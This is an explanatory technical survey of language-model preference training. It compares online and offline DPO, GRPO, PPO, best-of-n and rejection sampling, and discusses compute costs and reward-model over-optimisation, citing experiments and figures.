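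Filtering may discard the prompts most worth learning, since these can be the ones the policy never solves. A larger group helps if the success rate is low but not zero. At a 1% success rate, a group of 64 has a 47% chance of containing at least one success, compared with 8% for a group of eight, but requires generating eight times as many responses. Reward model scores rarely tie exactly, so they leave fewer groups without a training signal.

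### Online DPO

In Guo and colleagues' online version of DPO, the policy writes two responses at each step, and a larger language model labels which is better. The researchers show the larger model each pair in both orders and average the scores, because model judges can favour whichever response comes first. The policy then takes one DPO step on the new pair. The gradient calculation holds the two responses fixed, as it would for a stored dataset, and does not account for how changing the parameters also changes what the policy would write.

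On summaries of Reddit posts, human raters preferred online DPO to offline DPO in 64% of comparisons, preferred offline DPO in 8%, and rated the rest as ties. The offline policy's win rate against the starting model dropped sharply from about step 3,500, while the online policy's kept rising. But the offline runs used human labels and the online runs used a model's labels, so fresh responses were not the only difference. It is also easy to change what a model judge prefers. When Guo and colleagues told the judge to prefer shorter responses, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to 40, and the summaries were still better than the starting model's.

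The DPO loss also keeps the policy close to the reference model more reliably when the pairs are fresh. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, approximate the loss near the starting point and find a term that depends on the squared gap between the two responses' log-ratios. If both responses come from the current policy, the gradient of this term is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference model, so the loss restrains the policy as the original objective was meant to. If they come from the reference model, the two gradients match in this way only while the policy is close to that model. Further away, the term can lower the probability of both responses in the pair and raise the probability of responses that nobody has labelled.

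Online DPO can also use a reward model in place of the judge. Lanchantin and colleagues paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, and the method did about as well as GRPO in their tests.

### The costs

Generating responses often takes more time than any other part of training. Gholipour and colleagues found that it took 49% of the average step time on one workload and 58% on a version with longer reasoning, and they cite measurements of 70%, 85% and over 90% from other systems. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that a single round of generation takes 15 to 20 minutes for a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters.

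Running generation and training side by side helps, but does not remove the bottleneck. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run that used three of its four machines for generation. A small batch took 763 seconds to generate and a training step took 288, so the trainer's queue was nearly always empty. Saving, converting and loading new parameters added 182 seconds. As a result, the responses were about three updates out of date when the trainer used them. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation in most of their runs, so the balance depends heavily on the task and the set-up.

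Memory use depends on the algorithm. Classic PPO keeps four models in memory. GRPO removes the value model, and a checking program can replace the reward model. Some recipes, including *AgentMath* (2025), also leave out the KL penalty, so they don't need a reference model. That leaves only the policy, usually in two copies, one for training and one in the software that generates text.

Using those two copies can destabilise training. Gholipour and colleagues point out that the two programs can give the same token different probabilities, even with identical parameters, because they differ in numerical precision or implementation. This error directly affects the ratio that PPO and GRPO use, and no warning appears. Out-of-date responses also distort the update.

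Online training can also reduce the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over different tokens or responses. Training can reinforce only what the policy samples, which makes the policy sample it more often. In the extreme case, all the responses to a prompt are nearly the same and get the same score, so learning stops.

Clipping can make this worse. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to only 1.2% before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, while one at 80% can rise to 96%. AgentMath follows DAPO in raising the upper limit so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can rise more. Schulman and colleagues describe an older remedy, which adds an entropy bonus to the objective.

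### Over-optimisation

A policy trained against a reward model can keep raising its score while its responses get worse. Measuring this with people is expensive, because they would have to judge responses from many points in many runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as true quality. They used it to label pairs of responses, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

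They did this in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$, which samples $n$ responses, outputs the one that the proxy scores highest and involves no training of the policy. In both cases the gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores fitted these curves:

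$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method, and $\beta$ controls the decline. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and reaches zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then found that it held up to $n = 60{,}000$.

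Larger proxies gave higher peaks. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger policy did not over-optimise any sooner. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not make the policy any better at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

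In the same study, reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar change in score. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure for comparing how hard different methods have optimised, and comparisons of methods at equal divergence call for some caution.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may have learnt that longer answers are better because that was true of every answer in its training data. Random errors in the proxy can't fully explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved noise, picking high-scoring responses would partly pick lucky errors, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would still rise.

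Later work has extended these results to the amount of data and to methods without a reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence allowed. Ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. The measured peaks fitted $\sqrt{\log M}$ well, although for the smallest proxy plain $\log M$ fitted almost equally well. These experiments used best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled responses, so the law still needs a test on policies trained by reinforcement learning. DPO is not immune either. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that offline methods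 lose more quality than online ones as the policy moves away from its starting point.

### Why new human comparisons help

Training on fresh responses exposes a reward model's mistakes and then amplifies their effects. Of the earlier four responses, which scored 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, suppose the first is actually the worst, a confident answer that cites an invented source. A fixed dataset might contain nothing like it. Online training has produced it, so a person could now spot the mistake, but the training loop uses only the reward model that scored it too highly. GRPO gives the response an advantage of +1, the policy produces more responses like it, and later batches reinforce them again.

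A person comparing this response with the other three would reject it each time. Adding those pairs to the reward model's training data corrects its scores for the kind of response the policy now produces. Comparisons of the starting model's responses would help much less, because the policy no longer produces responses like those.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that splitting a run of distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant across rounds and that the distances add up, and it must eventually fail as the rounds get shorter.

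Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the idea over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model, used instead of people, labelled pairs of new responses to 1,000 instructions. Over-optimisation decreased over the rounds, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every set-up.

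Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from the fine-tuned model each round was the safest choice, since policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The experiments used small models and a simulated judge, so the number of useful rounds may well differ in practice.

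Human judgements are too slow and expensive to collect at every step, so researchers must decide when to collect them. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models With Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) study tasks where experts can judge only a few responses. They repeatedly optimise against a proxy reward, stopping each time at the point of over-optimisation.

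## Rejection sampling with a reward model

Best-of-$n$ and rejection sampling both use a reward model to improve a policy's answers without PPO or GRPO. Each samples $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-$n$ outputs that response, while rejection sampling collects the best responses to many prompts and fine-tunes the policy on them, as it would on human-written responses. Best-of-$n$ multiplies the compute needed for every answer by $n$ for as long as the system is in use, while rejection sampling needs the extra samples only for training.

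In the earlier example, four responses scored 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. Best-of-4 outputs the first. Rejection sampling trains the model to make the first more likely and discards the other three. To run DPO, a developer would keep two of the four as a preference pair, typically the first as the chosen response and one of the last two as the rejected one. The sampling and scoring are the same, but DPO also trains the model to make a particular bad response less likely, whereas rejection sampling trains only on the best one.

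### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Best-of-$n$ has no KL penalty, so $n$ alone controls how far its output departs from the reference model's. Suppose that no two responses get the same score and that each is very improbable on its own. Let $u$ be the fraction of the reference model's responses that a given response beats. For a single sample, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ samples ranks below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$. Its density is therefore $n u^{n-1}$, compared with 1 for a single sample, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

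$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The table gives this value in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It also gives the expected gap between the best response's score and the average score, assuming scores follow a normal distribution. The table also lists the highest possible win rate against a single sample, $n/(n+1)$, when the reward model's scores decide the winner.

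| $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Expected gain (standard deviations) | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 98% |

Returns diminish quickly. Going from one sample to four gains 1.03 standard deviations, going to 16 gains another 0.74, and going to 64 gains a little under 0.6 more. With 1,000 samples, the total gain is still only about 3.24 standard deviations. The divergence keeps growing, by between 1.2 and 1.4 nats for each fourfold increase after the first.

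With normally distributed scores, best-of-$n$ still achieves more than 90% of the gain from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective at each of the three divergences in the table. The exact solution gains $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ standard deviations, or 1.13, 1.92 and 2.52 at those divergences.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Many papers, including that of Gao and colleagues, have treated it as exact. In Beirami and colleagues' example, a model has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-$n$ can at most give the good answer every time, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, however large $n$ becomes, whereas the formula gives 3.17 at $n = 64$.

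The formula is accurate when the $n$ samples are unlikely to contain repeats, as with long open-ended responses. For questions with short, predictable answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that it overestimates the divergence even at about 20 samples. Comparisons that used the formula have, if anything, understated how well best-of-$n$ performs at a given divergence.

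They also analysed a rule that keeps sampling until a response passes a fixed score. By their formulas, this rule can win 80% of comparisons with 2.5 samples on average, while best-of-$n$ needs four. However, the rule's divergence from the reference model is 0.92 nats, compared with 0.64 for best-of-$n$.

### Fine-tuning on the best responses

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, turned best-of-$n$ into a training loop called reward-ranked fine-tuning. Each round samples $n$ responses from the current model for each of 2,048 prompts, keeps the top-scoring response to each prompt, and fine-tunes the model on the responses kept. The loop repeats until the reward stops rising.

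On Anthropic's dialogue data, the first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model had an average reward of 0.77 after supervised fine-tuning. RAFT raised this to 2.18 with 8 samples per prompt, 2.25 with 16 and 2.33 with 32. Quadrupling the samples from 8 to 32 added 0.15 to the 1.41 gained with 8.

PPO reached 2.08 with a strong KL penalty and 2.16 with a weaker one. On 100 test prompts, human raters preferred RAFT with 32 samples to the strong-penalty PPO model by 66 to 14, but to the weaker-penalty model by only 44 to 32, with the rest ties. The comparison somewhat favours RAFT, because Dong and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters with PPO so that its four models would fit into memory. RAFT can load one model at a time, so they used it to update the whole network.

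Repeated rounds of sampling and fine-tuning partly avoid the diminishing returns of drawing more samples. If fine-tuning reproduced the best-of-16 distribution perfectly, the best of 16 samples from the new model would be as good as the best of 256 from the old one. The two rounds would use 32 samples per prompt, plus the training. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that iterating was far more sample-efficient than always sampling from the starting checkpoint.

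In practice, fine-tuning captures only part of the gain. In the run with 8 samples, the starting model's best-of-8 responses averaged 2.91, compared with 2.18 for single responses from the trained model. A developer with enough compute to generate several responses to every request may therefore still prefer best-of-$n$.

The samples can come from a model other than the one being trained. Dong and colleagues also trained GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model whose reward started at −1.23. Training on its own best responses raised the reward to 0.21, and training on the best responses from the larger LLaMA model raised it to 0.74.

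### Rejection sampling in the statistical sense

In statistics, rejection sampling is a way to draw from one distribution by sampling from another and accepting each draw with a suitable probability. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, apply this idea to the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. Their method, RSO, accepts a response with probability

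$$\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. With $\beta = 0.5$, the four responses from earlier start with acceptance probabilities of 100%, 14%, 5% and 5%. With $\beta = 5$ these become 100%, 82%, 74% and 74%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, only the top response gets through, which is the ordinary best-of-$n$ rule. A developer who distrusts the reward model can therefore set $\beta$ higher.

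RSO samples 64 candidates per prompt from the fine-tuned model, accepts 8 of them, and groups these into pairs. A reward model then labels each pair by comparing the two responses directly, and the policy trains on the labelled pairs with a DPO-style loss. Liu and colleagues compared this with other sources of training data for a 770-million-parameter policy. The table gives win rates against the dataset's own responses, as judged by a large language model.

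| Training method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original human-labelled pairs | 67.7% | 24.0% |
| DPO loss on ordinary samples from the fine-tuned model | 69.0% | 39.6% |
| DPO loss on samples that RSO accepted | 71.9% | 41.0% |
| RAFT | 53.8% | 25.0% |

On dialogue, nearly all of the improvement came from replacing the dataset's responses with the model's own, and the acceptance rule added only 1.4 points. On summaries, human raters compared outputs from the three DPO-style methods. They chose RSO's 48% of the time, those from training on the original pairs 21%, and those from training on ordinary samples 10%. The model judge ranked the last two in the opposite order. The low RAFT scores appear to come from a single round of fine-tuning, so they are not a fair test of the repeated loop.

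The selection itself mattered on summaries. Pairing up all 64 candidates gave a win rate of 68.8%, compared with 71.9% when only the 8 accepted ones were paired. Liu and colleagues tried four values of $\beta$, which included zero, and 0.5 did best.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Rejection sampling became prominent through Meta's open models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of a chat model, each trained with newer human comparisons and a better reward model. Meta used only rejection sampling up to the fourth version. After that, it ran PPO on the resulting model, then sampled again.

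"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" compares rejection sampling with PPO in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling explores many responses per prompt, but all of them come from the model as it stood at the start of the round. PPO draws one response per prompt, from a policy updated in the previous training step. The paper estimates the possible gain from rejection sampling by scoring up to 100 samples per prompt. The highest score kept rising with the number of samples, while the median stayed flat.

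Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated samples. The smaller models trained on its highest-scoring responses, which gave them some of its abilities and saved the compute needed to sample from each model separately.

Up to the third version, each round trained only on samples from the version just before it. The model improved overall, but some skills got worse. For example, the third version was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. From then on, the researchers also included the best samples from all earlier rounds. They report that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but give no figures. This kind of forgetting is easy to miss, because a reward model that averages over many qualities can give a higher score to a model that has lost one of them.

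*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a pipeline of six rounds, each with new human comparisons. For each prompt, the developers typically sampled 10 to 30 responses, usually from the best checkpoint of the previous round, and used the reward model to select one. They used the selected responses for supervised fine-tuning, together with other data, much of it also written by models. They then applied DPO to separate pairs that people had labelled. The responses in each pair came from different models, and the developers kept only pairs where the annotator had rated one response "better" or "significantly better" than the other.

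The developers also tried PPO, but they chose DPO because it needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks like IFEval, whose instructions a program can check. They gave no scores for this comparison, so it is weak evidence about the two algorithms in general. Each round of DPO mainly used the latest comparisons, between responses from the best recent models, so the result also doesn't show that a fixed dataset beats fresh data. The developers added a fine-tuning term with a weight of 0.2 to the DPO loss to keep chosen responses from losing probability.

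The developers did not use rejection sampling for tool use, such as calling a search engine, after seeing no gain on their benchmarks. Training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own unfiltered coding data also did not help and could make it worse, although the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models improved when trained on data from a stronger model.

For code, they therefore added information the model did not have. A program checked each solution's syntax and ran it against tests, and the model revised the solutions that failed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision.

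### Discarding the bad answers

Fine-tuning only on the selected responses ignores most of the information in the scores. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, measured how much accuracy this loses on maths problems. A program checked the final answers, so reward model errors could not affect the results. Each iteration used 1,024 prompts, with four responses per prompt. The table shows the average accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

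| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8% | – |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Reinforce is the plain policy gradient, using a score of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one instead of the advantage. RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT. RAFT and RAFT++ train only on correct answers, yet RAFT++ comes within a point of GRPO on both models. Training on wrong answers evidently added little to the final accuracy in this setting.

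RAFT++ learnt faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, then slowed down, and GRPO overtook it. The RAFT++ policy's entropy had fallen quickly, leaving it fewer lines of reasoning to sample. When Xiong and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, entropy stayed higher and later results improved. Lowering the probability of wrong answers, as GRPO does, may help mainly by keeping the policy varied.

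Prompts with only wrong answers can also do harm, because Reinforce lowers the probability of all four responses and has no correct one to make more likely. Removing these prompts improved Reinforce substantially, while removing only the prompts with all-correct responses did little. Reinforce-Rej, a version that removed both kinds of prompt, scored 56.4% and 28.5%, level with GRPO.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO outperforms Reinforce mostly because it ignores these uniform groups. One of their results fits this explanation poorly. Subtracting the group's average score also cancels the signal from prompts whose responses are all wrong, but a version of Reinforce with only that change did no better than the original.

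Rejection sampling, like GRPO, helps little on prompts that the policy almost never answers well. If a program checks the answers, a prompt with no correct sample adds nothing to the training data. But a reward model always ranks some response first, so unless the developer also sets a minimum score, the policy trains on the best of $n$ bad answers.

STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) handles difficult problems by including the correct answer in the prompt, so the model only has to write the reasoning that leads to it.

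Strict filtering also shifts the training data towards easy prompts. The Llama 3 developers at first kept only coding examples that an earlier version of the model had rated acceptable in both correctness and style. Benchmark results fell, mainly because the filter removed a disproportionate share of the hard prompts. Results recovered after the developers revised some of the hardest examples until they passed the filter.

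### When the highest score is an error

Sampling more responses also makes best-of-$n$ more likely to select one that the reward model overrates. Suppose the model overrates one response in 1,000 by three points, enough to rank it first. The model's average error is tiny, but best-of-$n$ selects an overrated response whenever it samples one. This happens 0.4% of the time with 4 responses, 6% with 64, and 63% with 1,000.

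Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound on how far best-of-$n$ falls short of a better target policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and provided that $n$ is large enough compared with $C$, it is

$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim \frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon \sqrt{n}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses, and $C$ measures how rarely the reference model produces what the target policy would. If the target policy always gives one particular response, and the reference model gives it with a probability of 1%, $C$ is 100. Drawing more samples shrinks the left-hand term because a good response is more likely to appear, but it increases the right-hand term because the samples are also more likely to include a response that the reward model badly overrates. The best $n$ grows as $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$,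 so halving the reward model's error raises it by a factor of about 1.6.

Nobody knows $C$ or $\varepsilon$ for a given prompt, so Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious rule called inference-time pessimism. The probability of accepting a response grows only linearly with the amount by which its reward exceeds a cut-off, and a separate parameter sets how cautious the rule is. Beyond a certain point, drawing more samples can't push the rule's performance below a guaranteed level.

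They compared the two rules at up to 8,192 samples per prompt, using four reward models with 1.4 billion to about 8 billion parameters. The table shows the relative change in Mistral-7B's accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ArmoRM | +63.7% | +53.2% |

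Selecting an answer from 8,192 samples gave much better results than taking a single sample with the strongest reward model, but worse results with the weakest. With the strongest model, the pessimistic selection rule lowered the score by about 10 points. The quality of the reward model mattered far more than the selection rule, even though the pessimistic rule's caution parameter had been tuned.

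Llama 3's pipeline draws 10 to 30 samples, far fewer than 8,192, but selection compounds over repeated rounds. If fine-tuning reproduced the selected samples perfectly and the reward model never changed, four rounds of best-of-10 would apply as much selection as one round of best-of-10,000. This is another reason to retrain the reward model between rounds, as Meta did.

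## What controlled comparisons of offline and online training found

Online training usually takes several times as much compute as DPO, so developers need to know how much better its results are. They can't learn this from most comparisons, because a typical DPO run and a typical PPO run differ in almost everything, including the loss, the responses, the source of judgement, the compute and the final distance from the reference model. If one policy turns out better, any of these differences could be the reason.

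Tuning can also determine whether PPO improves a model or makes it worse. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a 34-billion-parameter model on programming problems from the APPS benchmark. With a batch size of 64, the trained model solved 18.0% of the easiest problems within five attempts, while the fine-tuned model it started from solved 38.6%. Normalising the advantages, using much larger batches and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy raised PPO's figure to 44.4%.

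### The same loss with stored and fresh responses

Tang and colleagues removed most of these differences by using the IPO loss in both arms and changing only the source of the responses. The offline arm trained on pairs from a fixed dataset. The online arm sampled two responses from the current policy at each step and used a preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts the better one, to choose the winner.

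Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large "golden" model in place of human judges. The procedure was as follows:

1. Train a golden preference model with 11 billion parameters on an existing set of human comparisons.
2. Relabel every pair in that set with the golden model.
3. For the offline arm, train a policy with 770 million parameters directly on the relabelled pairs.
4. For the online arm, train a proxy preference model of the same size on those pairs, then train the policy against the proxy.
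5. Have the golden model compare each policy's responses with those of a fixed baseline, a policy trained online against the golden model itself.

Both arms therefore relied on the same labels. They also began from the same model, fine-tuned to imitate both the chosen and the rejected responses in the datasets. The stored responses were close to what this model would write anyway, so the offline arm had a better start than many DPO runs get. Tang and colleagues also tuned the offline arm more, trying several learning rates, regularisation strengths and run lengths, while they used a single configuration online.

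The comparison used KL divergence from the starting model as the budget and plotted win rate against it. It did not equalise compute, and the online arm used more. Using divergence as the budget is more reasonable here than in a comparison of PPO with best-of-$n$, because both arms use the same loss.

The experiment covered four datasets: OpenAI's Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and chatbot comparisons from Chat Arena. On all four, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Online training reached a higher peak on every dataset, with a clear lead on summaries and helpfulness and a smaller one on the other two. It was also generally better at any given divergence from the starting point.

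### Replaying the online data

One possible explanation is that online training uses a wider variety of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on the saved file. When they kept the original order, the new policy went through the same updates as the online one and performed about as well. Then they shuffled the file, so the policy trained on the same data but saw some responses long before or long after it would have written them. The results were little better than those of ordinary offline training.

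A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the pairs don't have to come from exactly the current policy. This is reassuring for anyone who runs generation and training at the same time. Training on the fully shuffled file came much closer to the online result on Chat Arena than on the other tasks, but getting that file still requires completing an online run.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether low-quality stored responses explained the weaker results of offline training. They built a dataset in which both responses in every pair came from the final policy of an online run, and the golden model labelled each pair. Policies trained offline on these high-quality responses improved only slightly on the starting model. In theory, they should have outperformed the policy that wrote the data, but the theory assumes that any response could appear in the dataset, and a highly trained policy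 writes only a narrow range of responses.

Results from other mixtures suggested that the data's closeness to the starting model matters more. Pairs with one response from the starting model and one from a policy 800 steps into online training worked about as well as the original dataset. Pairs from policies at 800 and 4,000 steps worked worse, even though they also combined responses from policies of different strength. Geng and colleagues later got good results from pairs written entirely by other models, so closeness to the starting model can't be essential.

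### Accurate classification and good writing

DPO and IPO train the policy as a classifier. It classifies a pair correctly if training has raised the probability of the chosen response by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. The offline policies reached 60% to 70% accuracy on the preference dataset. The online policies stayed just under 50%, no better than chance, but wrote better responses.

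Tang and colleagues found little evidence that the offline arm lost because its policies were weaker classifiers than the proxy preference models, which classified 70% to 90% of their training pairs correctly. Among the offline policies, classification accuracy had almost no correlation with the quality of the writing. Lanchantin and colleagues make the related theoretical point that a fall in the DPO loss does not guarantee a rise in expected reward.

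The online policies' low accuracy makes sense because the set of responses they train on keeps changing. An online policy trains on the responses it currently writes, and as soon as it gets better at telling those apart, it begins to write different ones. Training still moves probability towards better responses.

The offline policies improved less directly, often classifying a pair correctly by making both responses less likely and the losing one much less likely. Razin and colleagues studied this effect, called likelihood displacement. The dataset's winning responses became less likely in every arm, most steeply offline. None of the policies, online or offline, could reliably pick the better of two of its own responses, so all were probably far from the theoretical optimum.

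### Other losses and larger policies

Tang and colleagues also tried a loss that fine-tunes the policy on only the better response in each pair. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets they report, but on Chat Arena offline training was just as good, and slightly better at high divergence. With this loss, the shuffled file gave about the same results as online training. The order of the data may therefore matter mainly for losses that lower the probability of some responses, since this achieves little if the policy has already stopped generating them.

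Online training still outperformed offline training with policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Ordinary offline training caught up only slowly as the policies grew. Training on the shuffled file closed much more of its gap on two of the three tasks, so variety in the data may explain more of the online advantage in large models than in small ones.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they used only open datasets and did not test state-of-the-art models. The golden model both labelled the data and judged the results, so the experiment measures how well each method performs by that model's preferences rather than people's.

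### PPO against DPO

Xu and colleagues compared complete methods, so their results combine the effects of the loss, the data and the reward. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%. The gap was smaller with iterative DPO, which used new responses labelled by a reward model. GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses in 36% of those comparisons and iterative DPO's in 28%.

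The differences were much larger on programming problems. The table shows the share of CodeContests problems solved when each model wrote 1,000 programs and submitted ten that passed the public tests. For APPS, it shows the share of the easiest problems solved within five attempts.

| Method | CodeContests, 34B | APPS, 7B | APPS, 13B | APPS, 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.2% | 30.0% | 33.7% | 38.6% |
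| DPO | 0.0% | – | – | – |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2% | 20.9% | 33.0% | 34.2% |
| PPO | 22.4% | 29.4% | 36.4% | 44.4% |

The zero comes from a failed DPO run. The model trained on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, and after one pass it wrote many meaningless fragments. Iterative DPO is a fairer comparison because it used the model's own programs and real test results, but at every model size it still did worse than the fine-tuned model it started from. PPO improved only the two larger models.

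Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's problems to responses that the dataset doesn't contain. Their example has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B 50% of the time each and never gives C. The dataset holds one pair, in which A beats B. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the policy never gives B, so a policy that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time fits the data perfectly. PPO's KL penalty rules this policy out because the reference model never gives C. No real language model gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so their small simulation is better evidence. In that simulation, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the dataset from 11% to 23%.

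### Better data or a better algorithm

Changing the data can matter more than changing the algorithm. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels responses for both safety and helpfulness. The table gives the share of safe responses and a helpfulness score on which Beaver, a model released with the dataset, scores zero.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
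|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, filtering out pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, filtering out pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO after the same fine-tuning | 99.6% | +4.47 |

Preparing the model and filtering the pairs raised DPO's safety rate by 40 percentage points, leaving it about 4 points behind PPO. Dropping pairs of two safe responses made the model safe but unhelpful, because those were the pairs that taught it which safe answer was more useful. No version of DPO matched PPO on both safety and helpfulness.

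Experiments for the open Tülu 2.5 models led to a similar conclusion about the algorithm. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) summarises them as finding that PPO can slightly outperform DPO on several benchmarks, and that larger reward models and synthetic preference data improve results. The experiments also compared 14 preference datasets. The best were synthetic and diverse, with each aspect of a response judged separately. Correctly identifying the better response in each pair mattered more than having two excellent responses.

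### Comparisons on newer models

Later work mostly confirms that online training can do better, but its lead ranges from nothing to more than 20 percentage points.

Spangher and colleagues ran 17 algorithms more than 3,500 times on 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. IPO, DPO, GRPO, a simple policy gradient and fine-tuning on the best of $n$ responses all finished near the top. Their version of DPO collected new preferences during training, so the study does not compare offline with online training. It suggests that the choice of loss matters fairly little when models train on newly generated responses. PPO was not in the leading group, perhaps because every algorithm was tuned over only three values for each of three settings. The judge was also only about 70% accurate.

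Li compared DPO with a version of GRPO on grade-school maths problems. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 32.5% and DPO 34.0%, and GRPO cost 46 times as much. With 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO scored 58.0% and DPO 49.1%. Li attributes this to the larger model writing enough correct solutions for online training to reinforce. On MATH, a harder benchmark that neither method had trained on, the larger model scored 26.6% with GRPO and 26.5% with DPO. GRPO's lead on the grade-school problems may therefore have come largely from presenting answers in the expected format.

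Online sampling did not always work well either. Another GRPO variant, which applied its loss to whole responses rather than single tokens, reached only 39.6% at 1.5 billion parameters, well below DPO. Li did not run any online method on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models.

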